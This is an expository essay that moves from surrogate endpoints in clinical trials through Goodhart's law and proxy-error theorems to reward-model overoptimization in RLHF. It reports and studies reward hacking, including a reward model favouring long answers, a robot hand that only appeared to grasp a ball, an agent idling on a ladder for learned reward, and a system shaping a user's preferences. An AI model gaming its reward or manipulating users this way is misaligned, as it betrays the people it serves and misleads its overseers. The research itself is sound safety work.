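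Extra beats may still be a good predictor of death, and the results fit more than one causal explanation. If the beats and the deaths only shared a cause, suppressing the beats would have made no difference to the deaths, so the drugs must have harmed patients in some other way. But the beats might also have been dangerous themselves, with the harm from the drugs outweighing the benefit of suppressing them. Fleming and DeMets say they can only speculate about why treatments like these fail, since doctors don't fully understand either the disease or the drugs.

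### Prentice's conditions

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, the *true endpoint*. Surrogates are attractive because a trial that counts deaths can take years and may need thousands of patients.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments affect it is also a valid test of whether they affect the true endpoint. He then gave conditions under which this would hold. Let *x* be the treatment, *S* the patient's record on the surrogate up to time *t*, and λ the death rate at time *t* among patients still alive. (The true endpoint need not be death, but this makes the conditions easier to follow.)

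1. λ(*t*; *S*, *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*). Once we know a patient's record on the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the risk of death.
2. λ(*t*; *S*) ≠ λ(*t*). The record on the surrogate does tell us something about that risk.

If a treatment changes the death rate, the first condition guarantees that it also changes the surrogate. To infer a change in the death rate from a change in the surrogate, we also have to exclude changes that cancel out. A drug might lower the surrogate in some patients and raise it in others, leaving the average risk the same. Prentice thought it was usually harmless to assume that this doesn't happen, but he wanted researchers to justify the assumption. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that his conditions are equivalent to his definition only when both endpoints are yes-or-no outcomes.

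In the arrhythmia trial, the first condition holds only if patients with the same record of extra beats have the same risk of death, whether they are taking flecainide or a placebo. If that were true, and fewer beats meant less risk, suppressing the beats would have reduced deaths. Since deaths rose, at least one of these assumptions was false.

The conditions concern particular treatments, so no measurement is a valid surrogate for every purpose. Prentice thought a record of people's smoking might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes, which can prevent cancer by getting people to stop. The same record would be useless for testing a pill meant to protect people who continue to smoke.

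The conditions also do not require the surrogate to cause the true endpoint. Prentice notes that researchers could use a later event as a surrogate for an earlier one that is hard to measure, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. A surrogate that is only a sign of the true endpoint can therefore meet the conditions, provided that it reflects the treatment's full effect on that endpoint.

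It is difficult to find a measurement that can stand in for the outcome of interest. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths from the disease in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to leave out only cancers that rarely kill, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer has the same risk of death whether or not she had been screened. Broadening the definition helps with the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

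Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates as he defined them. He pointed to a large trial in which the intervention group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but did not show the expected reduction in deaths from coronary heart disease.

### A perfect correlate

Fleming and DeMets warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that even a perfect correlation isn't enough to make a measure a valid surrogate.

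Suppose a blood test predicts organ damage. In the control group, every patient's damage is twice the test score, and in the group treated with a drug it is three times the score. The correlation within each group is perfect. If the average score is 10 in the control group and 8 in the treated group, the drug has lowered the score but raised average damage from 20 to 24.

Baker and Kramer drew this as a graph with one line for each group. A lower score means less damage only along a single line, and the treatment has moved patients to a steeper one. Prentice's first condition is, in effect, that the two lines coincide. If the lines differ, researchers could still reach the right answer by predicting both accurately, but Baker and Kramer thought earlier studies rarely made this possible, partly because each new intervention tends to produce its own line.

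Adenomas are growths in the bowel, and some develop into cancer, so preventing them is a plausible way for a treatment to prevent cancer. Two randomised trials found that aspirin reduced the risk of adenomas. Even if every bowel cancer begins as an adenoma, it doesn't follow that aspirin prevents cancer, because aspirin may prevent only harmless adenomas. Suppose 400 of 1,000 untreated people have adenomas, 100 of them dangerous. A drug that prevents 100 of the harmless ones reduces adenomas by a quarter without preventing any cancers.

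A trial tested whether the drug finasteride could prevent prostate cancer. Fewer men on the drug developed the disease, but a larger fraction of their cancers were high-grade, the more dangerous kind. This comparison counted cancers rather than deaths, so it did not show whether finasteride would save lives.

### Evidence across trials

Researchers now often check a surrogate by comparing many trials. They estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each trial, then test how well the first effect predicts the second. This differs from testing whether patients with better measurements live longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that proposed surrogates usually predict well which patients will fare better, but less often predict which treatments will help.

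Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. This surrogate sometimes works well. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* found that treatments' effects on the two were strongly related, and that the relationship was similar in patients with and without KRAS mutations. Tumour response was a poorer guide to progression-free survival.

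The evidence is less clear for advanced prostate cancer. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* analyzes 11 trials with 9,927 patients who had not yet received certain newer hormone drugs. Effects on progression, measured on scans, accounted for 69% of the variation in effects on survival, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 87%. According to one of the fitted equations, a treatment that halved the rate of progression would reduce the death rate by only about a quarter.

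Whether 69% is good enough depends on the standard. It is a medium correlation on a German health institute's scale, but it exceeds the 60% minimum that reviewers used for a valid surrogate in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*.

Many researchers use a surrogate outcome without discussing whether it is valid. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials, 17% of which had a surrogate as their main outcome. Researchers discussed the surrogate's validity in only a third of those. The same article describes rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood glucose in a well-run trial but later left the European market.

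### Before a sign becomes a target

A measurement that is only a sign of a good outcome, not a cause of it, may still work as a target if people can change it only by changing what causes the outcome. If they can change it in some other way, whoever sets the target needs to know how doing so will affect the outcome. A strong correlation in past data isn't enough to establish how people will change the measurement or what effect that will have, because the data may come from people whose measurements nobody was trying to change.

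The best evidence comes from similar earlier attempts to change the sign in which someone also recorded the true outcome. This limits how much effort a surrogate can save, since somebody has to measure the true outcome first, and researchers must still judge which interventions are similar. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Combined hormone therapy after the menopause also lowers cholesterol, and many doctors expected it to protect the heart, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Baker and Kramer suggest that the therapy may make the blood more likely to clot, which a cholesterol test would not reveal.

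Fleming and DeMets still recommend surrogates for screening new treatments in small, early trials. Baker and Kramer warn against drawing conclusions from a surrogate even at that stage if its only support is a high correlation. These positions are compatible if researchers use the surrogate to choose which drugs to test in a large trial, and then count deaths in that trial to find out which drugs doctors should prescribe.

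## Selecting by an imperfect proxy

When researchers use a blood test as a proxy to compare 100 drugs, and choose the one with the best result for a large trial, that result is probably partly due to luck. This would be true even if the test were equally informative about every drug. The more drugs they compare, the more luck is likely to have contributed to the best result. Luck may only make the chosen drug look better than it is, or it may make it a bad choice, depending on how often the proxy is badly wrong and about which drugs.

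### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail under selection pressure, which is how hard people search for high-scoring options or change things to raise the score. Garrabrant had set out the four ways in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the scores | A coach who picks the tallest person available gets a tall player, but probably not the best one |
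| Extremal | At extreme scores, the usual relationship no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that does not affect the goal | A man who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | Hopeful players lie about their height |

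Causal failure normally disappears when people only select and don't intervene. Recruiting skilled players produces a tall team, even though training short people doesn't make them taller. But the boundary between causal and regressional failure is not sharp. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a system that scores answers and has learned to favour long ones because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by its scores yields longer answers that are no better. The paper classes this as causal failure, but predicts that it will look much like regressional failure in practice.

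Extremal failure can happen because people have seen only a narrow range of cases. Someone who has measured only moderate winds may fit a straight line to a relationship that curves, or his gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In adversarial failure, other people exploit weaknesses like these or create new ones. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

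### The best of a hundred

Let *V* be the true value of an option and *U* its proxy score. Suppose that *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error independent of *V*, and that *V* and *X* both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Since *V* and *X* have the same distribution, we have no reason to attribute more of the score to one than to the other. The expected value of an option, given its score, is therefore half the score:

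E[*V* | *U*] = *U*/2

Suppose we choose the option with the highest *U* out of 100. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The variance of *U* is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and the highest *U* averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. The expected *V* of the chosen option is half of that, about 1.77. Choosing at random would give an expected *V* of 0, and choosing by *V* itself would give 2.51.

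The score overstates the winner's value by a factor of two, but selection still helps, and no other option has a higher expected *V*. Searching 10,000 options instead of 100 raises the winner's expected *V* from 1.77 to 2.72. Scoring the winner again with a second proxy of the same kind, whose errors are independent of the first's, gives an unbiased estimate of its value. For the winner among 100 options, the second score averages 1.77, because it doesn't include the errors that helped that option win.

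If the variances differ, the expected *V* is *U* multiplied by Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)). *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to overcome, because people who know the relationship between score and value can correct for it. The correction can change which option they should choose if some scores are more accurate than others. When *V* has a variance of 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 implies an expected value of 2.4, but a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected value of 2.

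### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are a well-known example. Suppose *V* is still normal, but the error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution.

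| Score | Expected *V* with normal error | Expected *V* with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

An option can score 100 by combining a value of 0 with an error of 100, or a value of 3 with an error of 97. In the heavy-tailed case, an error of 97 is only about 13% more likely than an error of 100, while a value of 3 is 90 times less likely than a value of 0. So options that score 100 are nearly all ordinary options with enormous errors, and an option that scores 3 is a better bet. Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest score when facing only regressional failure is therefore right for normal errors but wrong in this case.

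Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They considered the average *V* of all options that score at least *t*. As *t* increases, this falls back to the average *V* of the whole population, so that selection eventually gains nothing, provided that:

- *V* and *X* are independent;
- *V* has a finite mean;
- *X* is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, which implies that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it;
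- the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter than that of *X*, so that *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) tends to 0 for some *p* > 1.

More reassuringly, they also proved that the average *V* of the selected options grows without limit if *V* and *X* are independent, *V* has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors.

Light tails are not enough without independence. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, *V* is normal with variance 1. The proxy equals *V* outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside it has a normal error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of *V*, but almost every very high score belongs to an option inside that range with a large error. As the score rises, the average *V* at that score should tend to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because options with *V* near 1 need slightly smaller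 errors to reach a given score, and this advantage grows with the score. Their point still holds, since the average levels off instead of growing without limit.

A related theorem in the paper concerns a common safeguard in AI training. Developers reward a system for high scores but penalise it for departing from the behaviour of an earlier version, because they hope the scores are reliable for behaviour close to that version's. Suppose the system produces an output scoring a million once in every 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10. If those outputs are only as good as usual, the average true value stays the same. When scores have a heavy tail, the earlier version already produces extreme outputs often enough that the penalty for this change can be tiny. The theorem shows that such behaviour exists, but not that training would find it.

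### Weak, strong and benign

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation between *U* and *V* among the top scorers. In the weak form, the correlation falls to about zero as selection becomes stricter, so the proxy is no longer a useful guide. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

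By this definition, even normally distributed errors produce a very weak form of the law. In the first example, the correlation is 0.71 among all options but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, whose scores differ little. Yet *V* keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They redefine the weak form to mean that the average *V* stays below some limit short of its maximum, and the strong form to mean that it falls to its minimum.

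| Value and error | Average *V* as selection increases | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal and independent | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| *V* spread evenly from 0 to 1, independent exponential error | Rises, then stays level | Weak | Weak |
| *V* spread evenly from 0 to 1, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |
| *V* exponential, power-law error that tends to be larger when *V* is small | Eventually falls towards 0, its minimum | Strong | Strong |

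With an exponential error, once the cutoff is high enough, raising it removes the same fraction of good options as of bad ones, so the mix of options that pass stays the same. If the error averages 1, their average value stays at 0.58, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. A power law is a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls as a power of *x*. With such an error, a difference of 1 in *V* matters less and less as the cutoff rises, until the selected options are no better than average.

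For some heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective people can be before selection may become counterproductive. If the correlation between proxy and value is 0.9, they should select at least about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, they can select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Independent normal errors impose no such limit, so these figures are not a general rule, but they show that a high correlation alone does not guarantee that stricter selection will help.

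The average *V* can even fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of *V*, but a thicker tail for worse options. The worst options then make up more and more of the extreme scores. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal this problem.

When errors depend on value, a lighter error tail can also make the result worse. In the last case in the table, with the smallest possible error set at 1, the average *V* above a high cutoff *m* is roughly 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. At a cutoff of 10, that average is about 0.01 if *b* is 3 and 0.001 if *b* is 4. So we can't judge how dangerous a proxy is from the tail of its error alone.

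### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models value as depending on several attributes that compete for limited resources, with a proxy that counts only some of them. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which every proxy that omits one attribute is catastrophic.

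Suppose a school divides 100 teaching hours a month between reading and music. The true value of a timetable is its reading hours multiplied by its music hours, but inspectors count only the reading hours.

| Reading hours | Music hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The school improves as it moves the first 50 hours into reading. Moving more hours still raises the inspectors' figure but makes the school worse, and by the end it has lost everything it had.

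Omitting an attribute does not always cause this collapse. It happens only if the school can turn music hours into reading hours, the inspectors always prefer more reading, and a timetable with no music is worthless. If a timetable's value were its music hours plus ten times its reading hours, a proxy that ignored music would still lead the school to the best timetable. Similarly, ranking options by pleasure was safe for the town council until it could provide pleasure without knowledge.

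Neth (2026) objected that the model covers too few proxies, since a proxy might count everything people care about but weigh it too simply. Cross and colleagues therefore studied proxies that include every attribute. They assume that the human value function and the proxy are both continuous and increase whenever any attribute does, and that the set of feasible combinations is bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible combinations where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Some proxy that meets these assumptions will drive human value down to a given level or below if and only if human value is that low at some point on the frontier.

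For example, a restaurant's AI agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If cheap ingredients let it serve more meals, the agent could give up satisfaction entirely, even though it always prefers more satisfaction to less when the number of meals is the same.

### Rewards that never conflict

A proxy would be safer if people could never raise it at the expense of the true value. Skalse and colleagues (2022) investigated when this is possible in *Markov decision processes*, models where an agent moves between states and earns rewards for what it does. They call two rewards unhackable if raising the expected total of one can never lower that of the other. According to Cross and colleagues' summary of the result, essentially no such pairs exist, apart from trivial cases such as two rewards that rank all behaviour identically.

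Suppose the true reward for a sorting machine is 2 for each kilogram of paper and 1 for each kilogram of glass, but a proxy reward is 1 for each kilogram of either. If the machine sorts 2 fewer kilograms of paper and 3 more of glass, the proxy reward rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 1. Whenever two rewards give different relative weights to two activities, an agent that can freely vary how much it does of each can raise one reward while lowering the other.

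The assumption that the agent can vary its behaviour freely is crucial. If the machine has only three settings, which sort 10, 20 or 30 kilograms of each material, both rewards rank the settings in the same order, so raising one never lowers the other. A single harmful exchange is also enough to violate unhackability, so a proxy that fails this standard might still lead to a good choice.

### Right almost everywhere

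Cross and colleagues also ask whether developers can make an agent safe by checking that its values agree with human values in nearly every possible state of the world. They call the agent's values catastrophic if optimizing them ever more powerfully leads to the worst outcome by human standards, whatever the starting point or method.

Their simplest theorem assumes finitely many states, values between 0 and 1, and people who don't value all states equally and consider none perfect. A catastrophic set of values can then pass the check if the developers tolerate disagreement about even one state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. People value the four combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it. With 20 such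 switches, disagreement about one of more than a million combinations would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect. If they also distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic agent has to disagree with them about every perfect state and at least one other state.

In a second theorem, each state is described by a fixed number of quantities between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Human and agent values must both vary continuously across states and reach both 0 and 1. Developers sample states from a distribution with a probability density and require large disagreements between the two sets of values to be rare. However strict this requirement is, some catastrophic set of agent values meets it. Those values follow human values almost everywhere but have a narrow spike around the worst state, where samples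 would almost never fall.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such a spike is not particularly natural. They prove that these proxies exist but not that training is likely to produce one, which greatly limits what developers can conclude from the theorems. A harmless set of values would pass the same checks, so the risk depends on which values training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest that a bias towards simple functions might help to show which values those are, but the answer would depend on how one measures simplicity.

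### When a proxy remains safe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one with a known limit across all feasible options. Only the second provides a guarantee. Suppose *U* and *V* use the same scale and never differ by more than *d*. If *a* is the option with the highest score and *b* is the best option, then

*V*(*a*) ≥ *U*(*a*) − *d* ≥ *U*(*b*) − *d* ≥ *V*(*b*) − 2*d*

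If a score is never wrong by more than 3 points, the option with the highest score is at most 6 points worse in true value than the best option, however many options there are. The agent that valued a crash at 1 instead of 0 was wrong by the whole length of the scale.

Without such a limit, safety depends on how the errors behave. If *U* and *V* are jointly normal and positively correlated, stricter selection by *U* always raises the expected *V*, even when the error depends on *V*. This follows from a formula that Majka and El-Mhamdi derive assuming that *V* has a larger variance than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation. Independent errors are also safe if their tails are light enough to satisfy the second theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Even heavy-tailed errors can be harmless if *V* has a heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between *U* and *V* among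 the top scorers approaches 1 when *V* and an independent error both follow power laws and *V* has the heavier tail.

If a proxy counts every attribute but weighs them wrongly, optimizing it still leads to an acceptable outcome as long as every point on the Pareto frontier is acceptable. Sometimes people can ensure this by adding a constraint. The restaurant could forbid its agent to let satisfaction fall below a certain level, so the mistaken weights would affect only which tolerable outcome the agent chose.

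People can also limit how hard they select. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as *quantilizers*, which Taylor (2016) proposed. A quantilizer chooses at random from a top fraction of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible actions is disastrous. Even if every disastrous action scores highly, they make up at most 1% of the top 1%, so a random choice from that group has at most a 1% chance of disaster. Choosing from the top 0.01% could make disaster certain. This protection does not depend on the quality of the proxy, but it requires disasters to be rare among the actions the quantilizer starts with, and it means giving up some of the best options.

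Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will start to do harm. Developers cannot write down the true goal mathematically, so they cannot know how the proxy's error behaves at extreme scores. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default. The first claim is more convincing, because proxies equally correlated with the true goal overall can behave very differently at extreme scores, and past data contain few of those. The second is weaker because not knowing how heavy the error's tail is does not show that it is heavy.

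Developers might instead increase selection in stages, judge the true value of a sample of results at each stage, and stop when it no longer improves. This works only if they can judge the results without the proxy and reverse the damage if they go slightly too far. The true value must also decline gradually, but *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal failure involves a sharp change that is hard to anticipate.

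## Preferences, ratings and rewards as proxies in AI training

A company that wants its AI system to be helpful cannot easily measure whether an answer helped anyone. Many developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements. The reward model can score any number of new answers, and the developers train the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

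This score is several steps removed from the welfare of the person who asked. Suppose a man with a sore back asks an AI system what to do, and gentle walking would help him most.

| Step | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| From welfare to preference | He would rather stay in bed |
| From preference to choice | He would rather walk, but he picks the answer that recommends rest because it comes first |
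| From choice to a rater's judgement | A rater, whose back is fine, marks whichever answer sounds more professional |
| From judgement to reward model | The network gives long answers high scores because raters usually liked them |
| From reward model to behaviour | The system met only questions about backs in training, and it recommends walking to people with broken legs |

Small errors at each step add up. Suppose the preference has a correlation of 0.9 with the man's welfare, and the choice, the judgement and the score each have a correlation of 0.9 with the step before. If each step adds its own independent error, the correlation between the score and his welfare is only about 0.66.

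### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Economists commonly measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and infer preferences from what people would pay. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. People care about more than their own interests, so a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger gets what she prefers but may be worse off. People also have false beliefs. A man who buys a useless tonic gets what he prefers, but it does him no good.

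One repair is to count only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This solves the tonic case but not the kidney case, since the donor may know all the facts. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even these improved preferences does not constitute well-being. A defender could also exclude preferences that are not self-interested, but identifying them requires some idea of what is in the woman's interest, which the theory was supposed to supply.

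Hausman and McPherson still defend welfare economics, because they think it needs only an evidential connection between preference and welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them. Preference satisfaction is then a criterion of welfare, whatever the ground of welfare is, so hedonists and pluralists can both use it.

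How well self-interested preferences indicate welfare remains unsettled. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) objects that somebody still has to show that these preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence there is. That is hard without another measure of welfare to check them against, just as doctors can't validate a blood test without eventually counting deaths. Preferences are probably more reliable for weekly purchases like bread, where people have many chances to learn what they like, than for choosing a pension, where they may find out only once whether they chose well.

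In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the "preferentist" idea that an AI system is aligned with a person if it does as much as possible to satisfy that person's preferences. They argue that the preferences developers collect are typically only information about what we care about, not the things we care about themselves.

Whether people's preferences are the goal of alignment or only evidence of what is good for them affects what counts as success. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if alignment just means satisfying expressed preferences, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. Suppose an AI system keeps praising bed rest until a man with a sore back wants nothing else, and then recommends it. If the goal is to satisfy his preferences, the system has succeeded. If his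 preferences are evidence, the developers have a reason to discount this one, as a court discounts a coached witness's testimony.

### What a choice reveals

To infer preferences from choices, developers need a model of how people choose. The most common one in AI research, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people tend to choose the better option but make random mistakes. If *U*(A) and *U*(B) are the utilities of two options for some person, the probability that she chooses A is

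P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*U*(A) − *U*(B))))

β measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is large she picks the better option almost every time. If β is 1 and A is better by one unit, she chooses A about 73% of the time.

But she would also choose A 73% of the time if β were 2 and A were better by only half a unit, or if A were worse by one unit and β were −1, which describes someone who tends to choose what she dislikes. Her choices fit all three descriptions equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the one with a negative β. So the developers must assume something about how people choose, and assuming that people's mistakes are random is a poor option. People respond to how options are described, for instance, and give losses too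 much weight. Collecting more choices does not average out these errors.

A choice also doesn't show whether a person wants something as an end or as a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

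They prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can ruin the result. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. Suppose that at each step there it has a 1 in 100 chance of moving to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 unit per step. From the intermediate state it can go straight to the goal, which is worth 100 units, and then it returns to the common state. An agent that always goes straight to the goal from the intermediate state earns an average of 0.97 units per step.

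Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the intermediate state, because people approve of agents that have got that far. Under this reward, an agent that always moves on earns 1.03 per step, while one that stops in the intermediate state earns 5. Training for the learned reward therefore produces an agent that stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

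The standard way of learning rewards from choices can cause this mistake. It assumes people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward already earned in each. If they also consider what each is likely to lead to, the learned reward includes their expectations. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps from the same starting point, the method in the long run learns only how promising each state is.

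They illustrate this with work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to fetch a key, which would complete the level and end the game. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Rewarding progress often speeds up learning, but it becomes dangerous when the agent can collect that reward repeatedly and can reach the goal only rarely or once.

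### What raters judge

The person who compares the answers is usually an annotator, not the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers ask annotators how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than which answer they want for themselves. These are judgements about how good something is of its kind, and someone can call a recipe clear without wanting to cook it. On this view, RLHF trains a system to meet standards for a task and does not really align it with anyone's preferences, although developers often describe it as doing so.

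Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approve of this and want developers to do it openly. They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should meet a standard of good assistance that the people concerned have agreed on. It would not claim to know which of two hard options was better, and it would let people change their values without manipulating them. They accept that learned rewards can be adequate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how much time they would trade for comfort.

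Their proposal avoids treating a passing wish as the goal, but it removes few steps from the chain. Somebody must still judge whether an answer meets the standard, and appearances can mislead that person. In one early experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Developers must also combine the judgements of many raters. If most users say they would enjoy an AI system that reproduces copyrighted stories, counting their votes may be a good way to estimate enjoyment, but it leaves out the claims of the copyright holders. If most raters don't notice a kind of insult, the majority will rate it harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters whom the harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They warn against mistaking any such rule for the standard of rightness. A voting rule is part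 of a decision procedure, and developers can have good reason to use one without believing that votes make an answer right.

### Optimizing a reward model

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied how far developers can push a system towards high scores before its answers get worse. Doing this with human raters would have required a very large number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced the raters with a "gold" model, a network with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used it to score both answers in each of 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

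They then used the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, they had a language model generate *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to train the language model. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising as they optimized harder, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To measure how hard they were optimizing, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

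- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks when *d* is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.90, the best of 1,400 by 1.25, and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that its predictions held for up to 60,000.

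Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers tried the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

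Since the gold score fell, the proxies' errors cannot have been the harmless kind, which are normally distributed and independent of true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

But the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment. The experiment shows that one network's scores can stop being a good guide to another's, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Real users might have begun to dislike the answers well before the gold score peaked, and they might have liked some answers that received low gold scores.

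Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, though this too took the place of people. They asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence, the improvement in the gold score is roughly proportional to

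√min(ln *M*, *K*)

When *K* is smaller than ln *M*, the developers could gain by optimizing harder. When ln *M* is smaller, the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers, so more optimization does not help and may do harm. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

The formula also implies that extra data brings diminishing gains. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the best possible improvement by only about 41%. The formula levels off where the earlier one turns down, so developers can't use it to estimate the damage from optimizing too far.

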